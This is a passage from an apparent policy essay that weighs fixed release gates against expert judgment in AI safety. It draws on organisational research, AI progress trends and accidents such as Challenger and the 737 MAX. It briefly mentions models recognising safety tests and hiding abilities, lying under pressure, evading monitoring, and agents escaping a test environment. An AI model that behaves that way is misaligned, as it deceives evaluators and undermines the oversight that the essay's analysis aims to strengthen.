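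The formula also does not match one of their explanations. They write that neither rules nor improvisation works well when unpredictability is high, so even a well-organized firm captures fewer opportunities, and that the division by u represents this decline. Yet at the formula's peak, where x = e/u, performance is 1/e, or about 0.368, whatever the value of u. Without the division, the peak would rise in proportion to u, and the division exactly cancels that rise. In the formula, then, unpredictability does not lower the performance of a firm that adjusts its structure correctly.

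The formula does support their claim that unpredictability leaves less room for error. With u at 0.5, a firm comes within 10% of the peak with anywhere from 3.7 to 9.3 fixed actions. With u at 1, the range narrows to 1.8–4.6.

### From missed opportunities to missed dangers

A simulated firm that misses an opportunity loses only the attention it spent. The payoffs are also all close to 30, so no single opportunity matters much, whereas in AI safety one failure could outweigh every success.

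Suppose a company faces 100 dangers. Ninety-nine would each cause 1 unit of harm, and the last would cause 1,000. A loose process catches any given danger 90% of the time, while a strict process misses 20 of the small dangers but always catches the large one. If we count catches, as the simulation does, the loose process wins 90 to 80. But its expected harm is about 110 units, compared with 20 for the strict process. The loose process would have a similarly large advantage if it were the one that always caught the large danger. We can't learn from the simulation which process would catch it.

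The result about velocity may also change for safety teams. Simulated firms benefit from fast arrivals because they can pursue the best opportunities and ignore the rest, but a busy safety team can't skip a dangerous model. If the simulated firm had to handle every case, faster arrivals would use up its attention, and a fixed action takes only a tenth as much attention as an improvised one. Speed might then call for more structure. Davis and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility weakens the argument that speed calls for loose procedures.

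The simulation also treats improvisation as a coin toss. A biologist who examines an AI model should do better than chance, which strengthens the case for judgment. But the simulated firm has no reason to misread what it sees, while executives who want to release a model do, and that supports fixed gates.

The simulated rules also suit at least some opportunities from the start, and the overall pattern stays the same for all 200 steps, but an AI company has to write its rules while the pattern may be changing. Finally, the program chooses at random which features the firm misperceives, but when a model recognizes a safety test and hides an ability, the resulting errors all favor release. The finding that ambiguity does not change the best amount of structure may therefore not apply.

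Davis and colleagues say little about hazardous work. They suggest that nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers can use very extensive structure without losing much performance, but only when their surroundings are predictable. Their reasoning about patterns still seems to hold for safety, because a rule stays useful as long as new cases resemble the ones its author had in mind.

### How well contingency theory has held up

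A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions. For evidence about real organizations, Davis and colleagues cite comparisons such as Pisano's research on process development, which found that more structure worked better in the stable chemical industry and less worked better in biotechnology. They also cite research on business alliances, in which successful steel firms had dense networks and successful semiconductor firms had looser ones. These findings fit the theory, but industries differ in many ways besides predictability.

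Claudia Schoonhoven made a more basic criticism in *Problems with Contingency Theory* (1981), arguing that the theory was too vague to test properly. Saying that structure should "fit" the environment means that the effect of one depends on the other, but researchers rarely stated what form this dependence took, and their usual statistical methods assumed a simple one. When she tested more exact versions on hospital operating rooms, she found more complicated relationships than the theory suggested. The simulation partly answers her criticism, because a formula such as x = e/u is specific enough to be proved wrong. But nobody can test it on a real firm without a way to measure u and x.

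Lex Donaldson defended the theory in *The Contingency Theory of Organizations* (2001). He argued that a firm performs worse when its structure no longer suits its situation, and that poor performance eventually pushes it to reorganize until its structure fits again. This would explain why firms' structures tend to follow their circumstances. It could also make fit hard to study, since many badly matched firms would have changed or failed before researchers could study them. This process is unlikely to help much with AI safety, because a company with careless reviews may not perform any worse until a disaster.

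Fariborz Damanpour's *Organizational Innovation* (1991), a meta-analysis, found that organizations that concentrated decisions at the top tended to innovate less. It found no significant overall link between innovation and reliance on written rules. Burns and Stalker had treated hierarchy and detailed rules as parts of the same mechanistic system. Damanpour's result suggests that the two can have different effects, and that a company might write firm rules without losing much flexibility if it also lets its experts make decisions. However, he studied innovation, not accident prevention.

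Newer firms may need more structure than the theory implies. In *Revisiting Burns and Stalker* (2006), Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch found that internet start-ups with more clearly defined roles did better than looser ones, even though their industry was new and turbulent. Davis and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their simulation, advising young organizations to add structure quickly in every environment because such organizations usually start with too little.

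This research supports the general idea of fit more strongly than any particular formula for it. An AI company can use it as a reason to ask how predictable its problems are, but not to work out how many rules to write.

### How regular AI progress is

The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then run an AI agent on each task six times. They fit a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

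In a January update, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since the record began in 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 at the slower rate and 6.9 at the faster one. A company that based next year's tests on the wrong rate would be off by a little less than one doubling, or about four months of progress at the faster rate. The change is rapid but still regular enough to plan for.

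Forecasts have nonetheless gone wrong quickly. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. But METR's margin of error for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the improvement over five hours could have been anywhere from 6% to thirteenfold, and it was hard to say how wrong she had been.

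The margin was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a new update in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. For example, models asked to design new tests of AI produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Forecasts based on coding may therefore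 be unreliable for other kinds of work.

### Breaks in the trend

Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

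A trend that suddenly doubles its slope is a different problem from the disorder in the simulation. Forecasts can be good for years, fail when the slope changes, and become good again once forecasters notice the new slope. A company can partly protect itself by setting an expiry date on any rule that relies on a trend.

By November 2026 there were signs of another break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

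*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts that began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. Each company's pace of improvement therefore doubled once, at different times. If Anthropic simply benefited from the same training methods later, its acceleration may be a single step and not the start of a self-reinforcing process.

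This disagreement affects how Anthropic should apply its own policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's threshold for AI research has two conditions: progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI use must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who had not seen the confidential evidence, thought both conditions already held. On nostalgebraist's account, the speed could satisfy the first condition while the cause failed the second, so people disagree about what the speed means even though it is roughly known. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called that assessment "uncertain".

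### A measure that misses half the training

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a simpler measure could help companies agree on the pace of development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. He published the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 so that other developers could begin to compare trends.

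Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then sharply faster, by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, it falls as much in seven weeks as it used to in a year. Anyone who had set a limit in 2025 by extending the old trend would have expected OpenAI to take several times longer to reach it than it will.

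Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in reply. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the essay, gives some striking examples, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

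| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and still scored 12 points below o3. A company that relied on loss alone would have expected GPT-4.5 to be the most capable of these models.

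According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that developers could change the loss figure by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Loss is also difficult to compare across companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which makes each piece easier to predict and the loss look lower. Kaplan therefore wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the degree to which AI speeds up AI research. This would be harder to manipulate, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

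### Forecasting a particular danger

A company could forecast general capability perfectly and still not know which dangerous abilities its next model will have. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and that developers may not be testing for them yet.

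Researchers have had some success predicting scores on particular benchmarks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared how well six forecasting methods would have predicted results that were already known. They then predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, by the beginning of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved about 81%. The forecast was useful, but a score on a programming benchmark is much easier to predict than the harm someone could do with the model.

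A forecast about biology was much less accurate. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems. Most expected it to happen after 2030. Later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, more than five years earlier than they expected. Comparing this with the programming forecast isn't a fair test of the two subjects, because the biology experts gave their opinions while Pimpale and colleagues extended measured trends. But the error matters for safety frameworks, which often depend on expert opinion about abilities that nobody has tracked for long.

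Over longer periods, even the general trend is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically by 2030.

AI progress therefore seems easier to predict overall than in detail. The same is true in the predictable version of the simulation, where a firm doesn't know which features of the next opportunity will be 1s, but knows that most will be, so its best guess for each feature is 1. A safety team could use the overall trend in the same way. Once a model's general capability passed a certain level, the company would assume that the model had the dangerous abilities on a list unless testing showed otherwise. The company could write this rule without predicting when each ability will appear. The rule would cause false alarms, and it wouldn't cover dangers missing from the list, so investigators would still need freedom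 to look for those.

The rule would also depend on tests that people can interpret, and ambiguity may now be a bigger obstacle than speed. In the simulation, when firms misread a fifth of the features, their best performance was lower and the exact amount of structure mattered less. If that carries over to safety, a company with unclear tests would gain more from improving the tests than from adjusting its rules. More information doesn't always remove the ambiguity. METR reported that much of the private evidence behind its November assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

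## What fast-changing and hazardous industries show

Makers of computers, medicines and web software have also had to develop products without knowing what would change next, and researchers have compared their methods since the 1990s. Nearly all of these studies measured how fast a company finished a product or how good customers thought it was. They can suggest which process handles surprises well, but not whether that process would keep a dangerous model off the market. The evidence on safety comes mostly from famous accidents and a few organizations with unusually good records.

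### Computers and medicines

Eisenhardt and Tabrizi (1995), in *Accelerating adaptive processes*, compared two ways of developing a product quickly. They surveyed 36 computer companies in Europe, Asia and the United States about one major and one minor project each. Some projects used compression, which treats development as a series of known steps and squeezes them together. The company brings in suppliers, uses computer-aided design and starts each step before the previous one has finished. Other projects used an experiential strategy, in which developers assume they can't know the steps beforehand, so they go through many versions of the design and test them extensively.

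The experiential strategy was associated with faster development. Compression sped up development only in mature parts of the industry, where products were predictable. The experiential projects also had frequent milestones and a powerful leader, much like the strong units in Brown and Eisenhardt's later study, so their speed isn't clear support for loose processes. Detailed planning and rewarding people for meeting the schedule didn't help. Davis and colleagues later cited the same study as showing that planning made mainframe projects faster. The original paper doesn't seem to support this, even though Eisenhardt worked on both papers.

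Extensive testing can help a computer maker finish a product faster because it reveals faults that customers would complain about. Testing whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen does much less to improve what the company sells, so it is less likely to speed up development, and staff in a hurry have more reason to cut it short.

*Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning* (Pisano, 1994) examined 23 projects in which pharmaceutical companies developed manufacturing processes, to find out when it helps to learn in the laboratory before trying a process where the company will use it. For traditional chemical drugs, where scientists understood the process well, projects that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments finished sooner. In biotechnology, where scientists understood production less well, the extra laboratory work didn't seem to save any time.

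Davis and colleagues cite this study for the claim that companies do better with more structure in stable industries and less in changing ones. Pisano's result is narrower. He measured laboratory experiments, not rules, and he found no benefit from them in biotechnology but did not find that they did harm. His two groups also differed in how well people understood their work, which may matter more than how fast the work was changing.

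Pisano's distinction fits AI testing closely because in a safety evaluation, researchers try to learn in the laboratory what a model will do in use. If they have only a poor idea of how test scores relate to real behavior, they may learn little from running more of the same tests. A biotechnology company in that position could learn on the factory floor instead, but an AI company that waits to learn from use may learn about biological misuse from an attack.

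### Browsers and beta versions

The early internet software industry changed quickly and unpredictably. MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti (2001), in *Developing Products on "Internet Time"*, collected data on 29 completed projects at 17 firms, including Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers. To compare such different products, they asked 14 reviewers from trade journals and websites to rate each one from 1 to 7 against its competitors at launch. The reviewers then saw the average scores and rated the products again.

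Project managers reported how much of each product existed when customers first saw a prototype and when they first received a beta, an early working version. One firm released its beta with 34% of the functions in place, while another waited until the product was complete. Projects that got customer feedback earlier received higher quality ratings, and the timing of feedback alone accounted for more than a third of the variation in quality. A project whose feedback came one standard deviation later scored about 0.3 points lower, a sizable gap given that every product scored between 3.5 and 5.5.

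Firms that put relatively more effort into the product's basic architecture also did better. A manager at AltaVista explained that its designers kept the parts of a system independent, which made the system less efficient but meant that a change to one part wouldn't disturb the others. The firm accepted this constraint at the start so that it could change the product later. An AI company can do something similar by keeping its filters separate from the model, which lets it tighten the filters without retraining the model.

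One firm volunteered data on two projects, a success and a "poorly executed" one. The supposed success had followed its original specification closely, while the other's kept changing as competitors released new features. The reviewers preferred the product of the "poorly executed" project, which had also used fewer resources for its complexity. The firm's senior manager had apparently mistaken an orderly process for a good one. An outside auditor who checks whether an AI company followed its safety procedure could make the same mistake.

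However, the sample is small, with only 26 projects for the four factors in the final statistical model. The study also doesn't show that an industry's pace should decide its process, because every project came from the same turbulent industry, and MacCormack and colleagues accept that early feedback might help in stable industries too. Their measure of quality included how often the product failed, but not harm to anyone other than its users. Releasing an unfinished browser was a good way to learn because the worst result was usually a crash that annoyed a customer.

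### Outside approval of software changes

Many companies require a board or senior manager outside the team to approve changes to a live software system. This is one of the few gates whose effect on failures researchers have tried to measure across many organizations. The main evidence is in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, part of a long-running series of surveys by DORA, a Google research program. Almost 1,000 people who build and run software took part that year.

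DORA sorted respondents' teams into four performance groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to go live, how often changes caused failures and how quickly the team recovered. Respondents whose organizations required outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no link between formal approval and fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that approval could make failures more likely by slowing releases, which leads teams to put more changes into each one, and large releases are more likely to go wrong.

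Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. So a clear approval process was associated with good results, while approval by people far from the work was not.

Several things weaken the evidence against outside approval. Two of the four measures that define a low performer track speed, which approval is almost bound to reduce. DORA also observes that companies often respond to failures by adding approvals. The failures might therefore have led to the approvals, and a survey taken at one moment can't easily show which came first. Large companies also performed worse in general, and they tend to have both heavy procedures and tangled software.

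The failures were also mostly repairable. DORA counted a change as failed if it degraded the service and the team had to fix or undo it. The best teams restored service in less than an hour. When a team can reverse a mistake that quickly, waiting a week for a board meeting does more harm than it is likely to prevent. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

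The 2019 edition seems to be the latest one to test outside approval, and DORA's guidance page, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on it. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) measured how quickly developers review one another's code and found 50% better delivery performance in teams with faster reviews, but its list of measures doesn't include outside approval. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues' *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (2025), which drew on nearly 5,000 responses, focuses on AI and describes it as an amplifier of an organization's existing strengths and weaknesses. The 2019 result may not hold for teams that now use AI to produce far more code than anyone can review carefully.

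DORA recommends that another developer check each change, that automated tests catch errors early, and that the riskiest changes get extra scrutiny. It would keep the board for decisions that trade time to market against business risk, and the release of a frontier model is clearly one of those. Among the approval processes surveyed, the closest to a decision about a frontier model is one that requires outside approval only for high-risk changes. In *Accelerate* (2018), which used earlier surveys from the same program, Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that this process had no significant link with performance.

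### Choosing accidents to learn from

Evidence about catastrophic failure comes from case studies, because nobody can randomly assign safety processes to space agencies, and people tend to study the cases they have heard of. Suppose an industry makes 1,000 risky decisions, 900 by judgment and 100 by fixed gates, and both methods lead to disaster 1% of the time. Judgment would average nine disasters and gates one. Anyone who reads only the accident reports will conclude that judgment is more dangerous, although the two methods are equally safe.

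Accident reports also leave out the downsides of caution. When a gate blocks a harmless product, or an expert quietly overrules a bad rule, there is no accident to investigate. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important warning much easier to pick out than it was at the time.

Studies of very safe organizations have the opposite weakness, because researchers choose organizations that have had few accidents and rarely check whether less safe ones follow the same practices. A good record may also be partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan described a series of near-accidents in the American nuclear weapons system, which had looked extremely reliable from the outside.

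Case studies are better for explaining how a process can fail than for estimating how often it does. Their relevance also depends on whether the people involved faced anything like an AI company's situation.

| Case | Pace of change | Could people reverse an error? | Who could stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle launches | Slow, with nine flights in 1985 on boosters of much the same design | Not once the boosters had ignited | NASA managers at several levels, and in practice the booster's manufacturer |
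| Boeing 737 MAX | Slow overall, but a critical piece of software changed late in development | Boeing could correct the software, but not undo a crash | Boeing before delivery, and aviation regulators at any time |
| Aircraft carriers | Equipment changes over years, conditions on deck within seconds | Usually, until a plane touches down | Any sailor on deck who sees a danger |
| Fires and other emergencies | Minute by minute | Crews can often withdraw, but some losses are permanent | The commander at the scene |
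| AI medical devices | New software versions within months or less | The maker can restore an earlier version, but a patient may already have suffered harm | The maker and the regulator |

### Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the 1986 shuttle disaster for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was built in segments, and a pair of rubber rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers did not expect the gas to damage the rings, but it eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

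Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the ring could survive much more, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. No single decision looked reckless to the people making it, but over about four years they went from expecting no damage to expecting some on many flights.

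NASA had something resembling a gate. In 1985, after engineers found that gas had burned through one O-ring and reached its backup, the agency placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager responsible for the boosters then waived it for six consecutive flights. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the senior officials who approved Challenger's last flight knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

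The night before that flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold would stiffen the rings. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier launch, 53°F. NASA's booster manager objected that they were trying to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. The engineers' data were also weak, since gas had leaked past a ring even on a flight at 75°F. Under pressure, Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

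This history gives supporters of fixed gates many reasons to worry. Chris Painter of METR warned that this kind of slow acceptance of damage could happen if AI companies gave up yes-or-no thresholds. The slow acceptance of damage suggests that a company should compare each new model with its original safety standard, not just with the last model it released. The waivers suggest that a company should have to report every exception to someone who has no stake in the launch date.

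But Vaughan found that the managers mostly followed the rules, contrary to the familiar account that they broke them. NASA's procedures required numbers, and the engineers had a worry that they couldn't yet quantify. The agency's general launch rules already included a fixed gate, a minimum air temperature of 31°F, and Challenger passed it because the air temperature at launch was 36°F.

A different default might have helped. The engineers later complained that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. If doubt had automatically meant delay, their weak evidence would have been enough to postpone the launch. An AI company can adopt that default more easily than most organizations, because it can keep a model in-house while it gathers more evidence. But it may have more trouble noticing early damage. NASA recovered its boosters from the sea and could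 examine every ring, whereas a company may never find out that a model helped someone plan an attack.

### The 737 MAX

Airliners must meet far more detailed rules than AI models do. The rules failed for Boeing's 737 MAX, certified in 2017, partly because the plane changed after Boeing had assessed it. The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilot. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off.

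The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not fully understand how MCAS had changed. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not properly updated its certification documents, and that separate groups of officials had received only fragments of the information about MCAS. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees.

A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor feature. It had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

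A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more such accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. Chinese and European regulators grounded the plane before the FAA did.

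The Boeing case is awkward for both sides of the debate over AI. Boeing passed a detailed gate, enforced by a regulator with legal power, using a safety case that no longer described the plane. But leaving more to judgment would hardly have helped, since Boeing employees were already making many of the judgments. After the first crash, the FAA used its own judgment and chose to wait despite an alarming estimate.

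After testing a product, AI companies change it much more often than Boeing does. They may train a model further, connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer before it answers. A safety framework should therefore specify which changes invalidate earlier test results. It could base this on what a change allows the model to do, so that staff can't treat a large increase in its capabilities as a minor software edit.

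A regulator can ground a type of plane everywhere within days. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can similarly shut the model down, but it can't shut down copies that other people have already downloaded or stolen.

### Flight decks and fire crews

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described work aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. During busy periods, planes land about a minute apart on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and explosives. Many of the crew are around 20 years old, and people constantly leave and are replaced. The Navy manages this with strict ranks, written procedures and continual practice.

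Even so, the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing without asking anyone, and is expected to do so on seeing a danger. La Porte and Consolini later distinguished three ways of working in such organizations. In ordinary periods, people follow the formal hierarchy. At a high tempo, they defer to whoever has the relevant skill. In certain emergencies, they switch to procedures rehearsed in detail. So carriers improvise most when they are busy and follow some of their strictest rules in emergencies.

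A junior sailor can send a plane around again but can't order it to land. An AI company could copy this by letting any tester halt a release while allowing very few people to approve one. The Navy can tolerate many false alarms because each wastes only a few minutes and some fuel. Halting a major model's release is much more expensive, so testers may hesitate to do it and executives may resent them when they do. Making the first halt last only a day or two would help with both problems.

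Sailors also have no reason to want a plane to land on a blocked deck, whereas an AI company's executives may have strong reasons to want a release. The carrier example offers little guidance on how to restrain them.

The Navy also developed its procedures only after a great many accidents. The Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954. Losses fell steeply over the following decades, as the Navy redesigned its flight decks and, from 1961, standardized its flying procedures. Mengesha argues that AI governance can't develop this way, because the potential harms are so severe and the time to respond so short that learning from failures may be undesirable or impossible. An AI company can rehearse as the Navy does, but it has no comparable record of accidents on which to base its procedures.

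Firefighters face more varied situations than carrier crews. In *The Incident Command System* (2001), Bigley and Roberts studied how a large fire department in California used a standard command structure, which defines the jobs at an emergency and who reports to whom. Californian agencies had developed the system after a disastrous wildfire season in 1970, when crews from different departments struggled to work together.

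Bigley and Roberts found that this structure was much more flexible than an organization chart would suggest. The first officer to arrive takes command and fills other positions only as they are needed. People change roles as the fire develops. A commander may leave a decision to a lower-ranking firefighter who knows more about the particular hazard, while keeping formal responsibility. If a plan fails, the commander can pull everyone back and build a new organization for the new situation. Firefighters may also use tools in unusual ways or depart from standard procedure, within limits that protect the rest of the crew.

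Firefighters can improvise because they have trained on the same roles and keep one another informed about the fire. People who didn't know the standard procedure would have trouble telling a sensible departure from a dangerous one. This supports the idea that firm roles can make improvisation easier. But Bigley and Roberts built their theory from one department with a good reputation and did not compare its losses with those of departments organized differently.

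Incident command suits AI emergencies better than release decisions. If thieves steal a model's weights, or agents escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, staff have to act before they understand what has happened. Someone should already be in charge, and everyone should know how to shut systems down. Fire commanders improvise because the fire spreads while they deliberate. A company with an unreleased model usually has time to deliberate, unless the model is already doing damage inside the company, and commercial pressure is a poor reason to improvise instead.

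### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has had to fit a slow approval process to software that companies can retrain at any time. A company normally needs a new review before it significantly changes an approved device. If it needed one each time it retrained an AI system, it might leave a worse version in use for months.

In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans. Under the agency's final guidance for devices that use AI, issued two years later, such a plan has three parts. The maker describes the specific changes it expects to make. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update, and what standard each new version must meet. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.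 Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application. It should not release a version that fails the agreed tests, and it generally needs a new review for anything outside the plan.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a new brand of scanner, as long as the new version finds at least 95% of strokes in a separate set of scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could not use the same plan to make the software look for tumors, because that would give the device a new purpose.

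This is a fixed gate designed for a product that will change. It sets the boundaries and the test in advance, and lets developers improve the software within them. If Boeing had worked under a plan that limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees, the increase to 2.5 degrees would have required a new review, without anyone having to judge whether the change was important. Boeing or the regulator would still have had to notice and report it.

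However, a medical device has a defined purpose, and doctors can eventually find out whether its answers were right. The maker of a frontier model can't list everything customers will do with it, and the next generation may have abilities nobody thought to include in a plan. Such plans would suit smaller, more frequent decisions better, such as updating a filter, exempting a group of customers from it or giving a released model a new tool. An AI company could specify which of these changes need only a standard test and which reopen the whole safety case. That would also leave its experts more time for new models, which are much harder to judge.

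The medical plans are too recent for anyone to know whether patients are safer under them than under repeated reviews. They also depend on a regulator that approves the boundaries in advance and can act against a maker who goes beyond them. If an AI company wrote and approved such a plan alone, it could widen the boundaries whenever a profitable change fell outside them.

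## What published frameworks fix in advance

A medical device maker needs the FDA's agreement to widen its change plan, but AI companies write and revise their own safety frameworks. It therefore matters a lot whether their promises are definite enough for outsiders to notice a breach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make some definite promises, but about different things.

Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, and it was still the newest version in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. OpenAI was rewriting version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still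 applied that version's thresholds on September 1.

The table marks a clause as fixed if an outsider with the facts could tell whether the company had followed it. A partly fixed clause limits the company's choices but leaves something important undecided.

| Clause | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (for AI research) | Partly fixed: "double the rate of progress" | Partly fixed: "1/5th the wall-clock time" | Partly fixed: "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
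| Test and pass mark | Left to judgment: "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" | Left to judgment: tests "indicate" that a model "may have" reached a threshold | Left to judgment: "some level of subjective analysis" |
| Required safeguard | Partly fixed: filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Partly fixed: "robust and effective safeguards" | Partly fixed: a recommended security level, plus measures that "may be determined" later |
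| Decider | Fixed: the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" | Fixed: "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject" | Left to judgment: "the appropriate governance function" |
| Deadline | Fixed: "every 3-6 months" | Partly fixed: "before they are deployed" | Partly fixed: "prior to the first external deployment" |
| Consequence of failure | Left to judgment: "would strongly consider pausing" | Fixed at the highest level: "halt further development" | Partly fixed: release "only after" a governance body accepts the risk |
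| Escape clause | Partly fixed: a duty to delay depends on "clear evidence" about competitors | Partly fixed: a "Marginal risk" section allows weaker safeguards on conditions | Left to judgment: "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate" |
| Rule for changing the policy | Fixed: "approved by the Board" after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Partly fixed: reviews "periodically or when we learn significant new information" | Partly fixed: a review "at least once a year" |

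The fixed clauses in Anthropic's framework all concern procedure. OpenAI's firmest commitments cover what happens at the highest danger level in its framework. Google DeepMind's framework has no clause that an outsider could fully check.

None of the three specifies a test for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) did, using a public benchmark called MASK to measure how often a model lies under pressure. xAI would accept a model for release if it lied less than half the time. Outsiders can easily check a limit like that, but it allows a high rate of lying.

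### OpenAI's halt

OpenAI tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI has to protect it adequately before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI has to stop developing it until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the closest to a fixed gate in the three frameworks, and it covers training as well as release.

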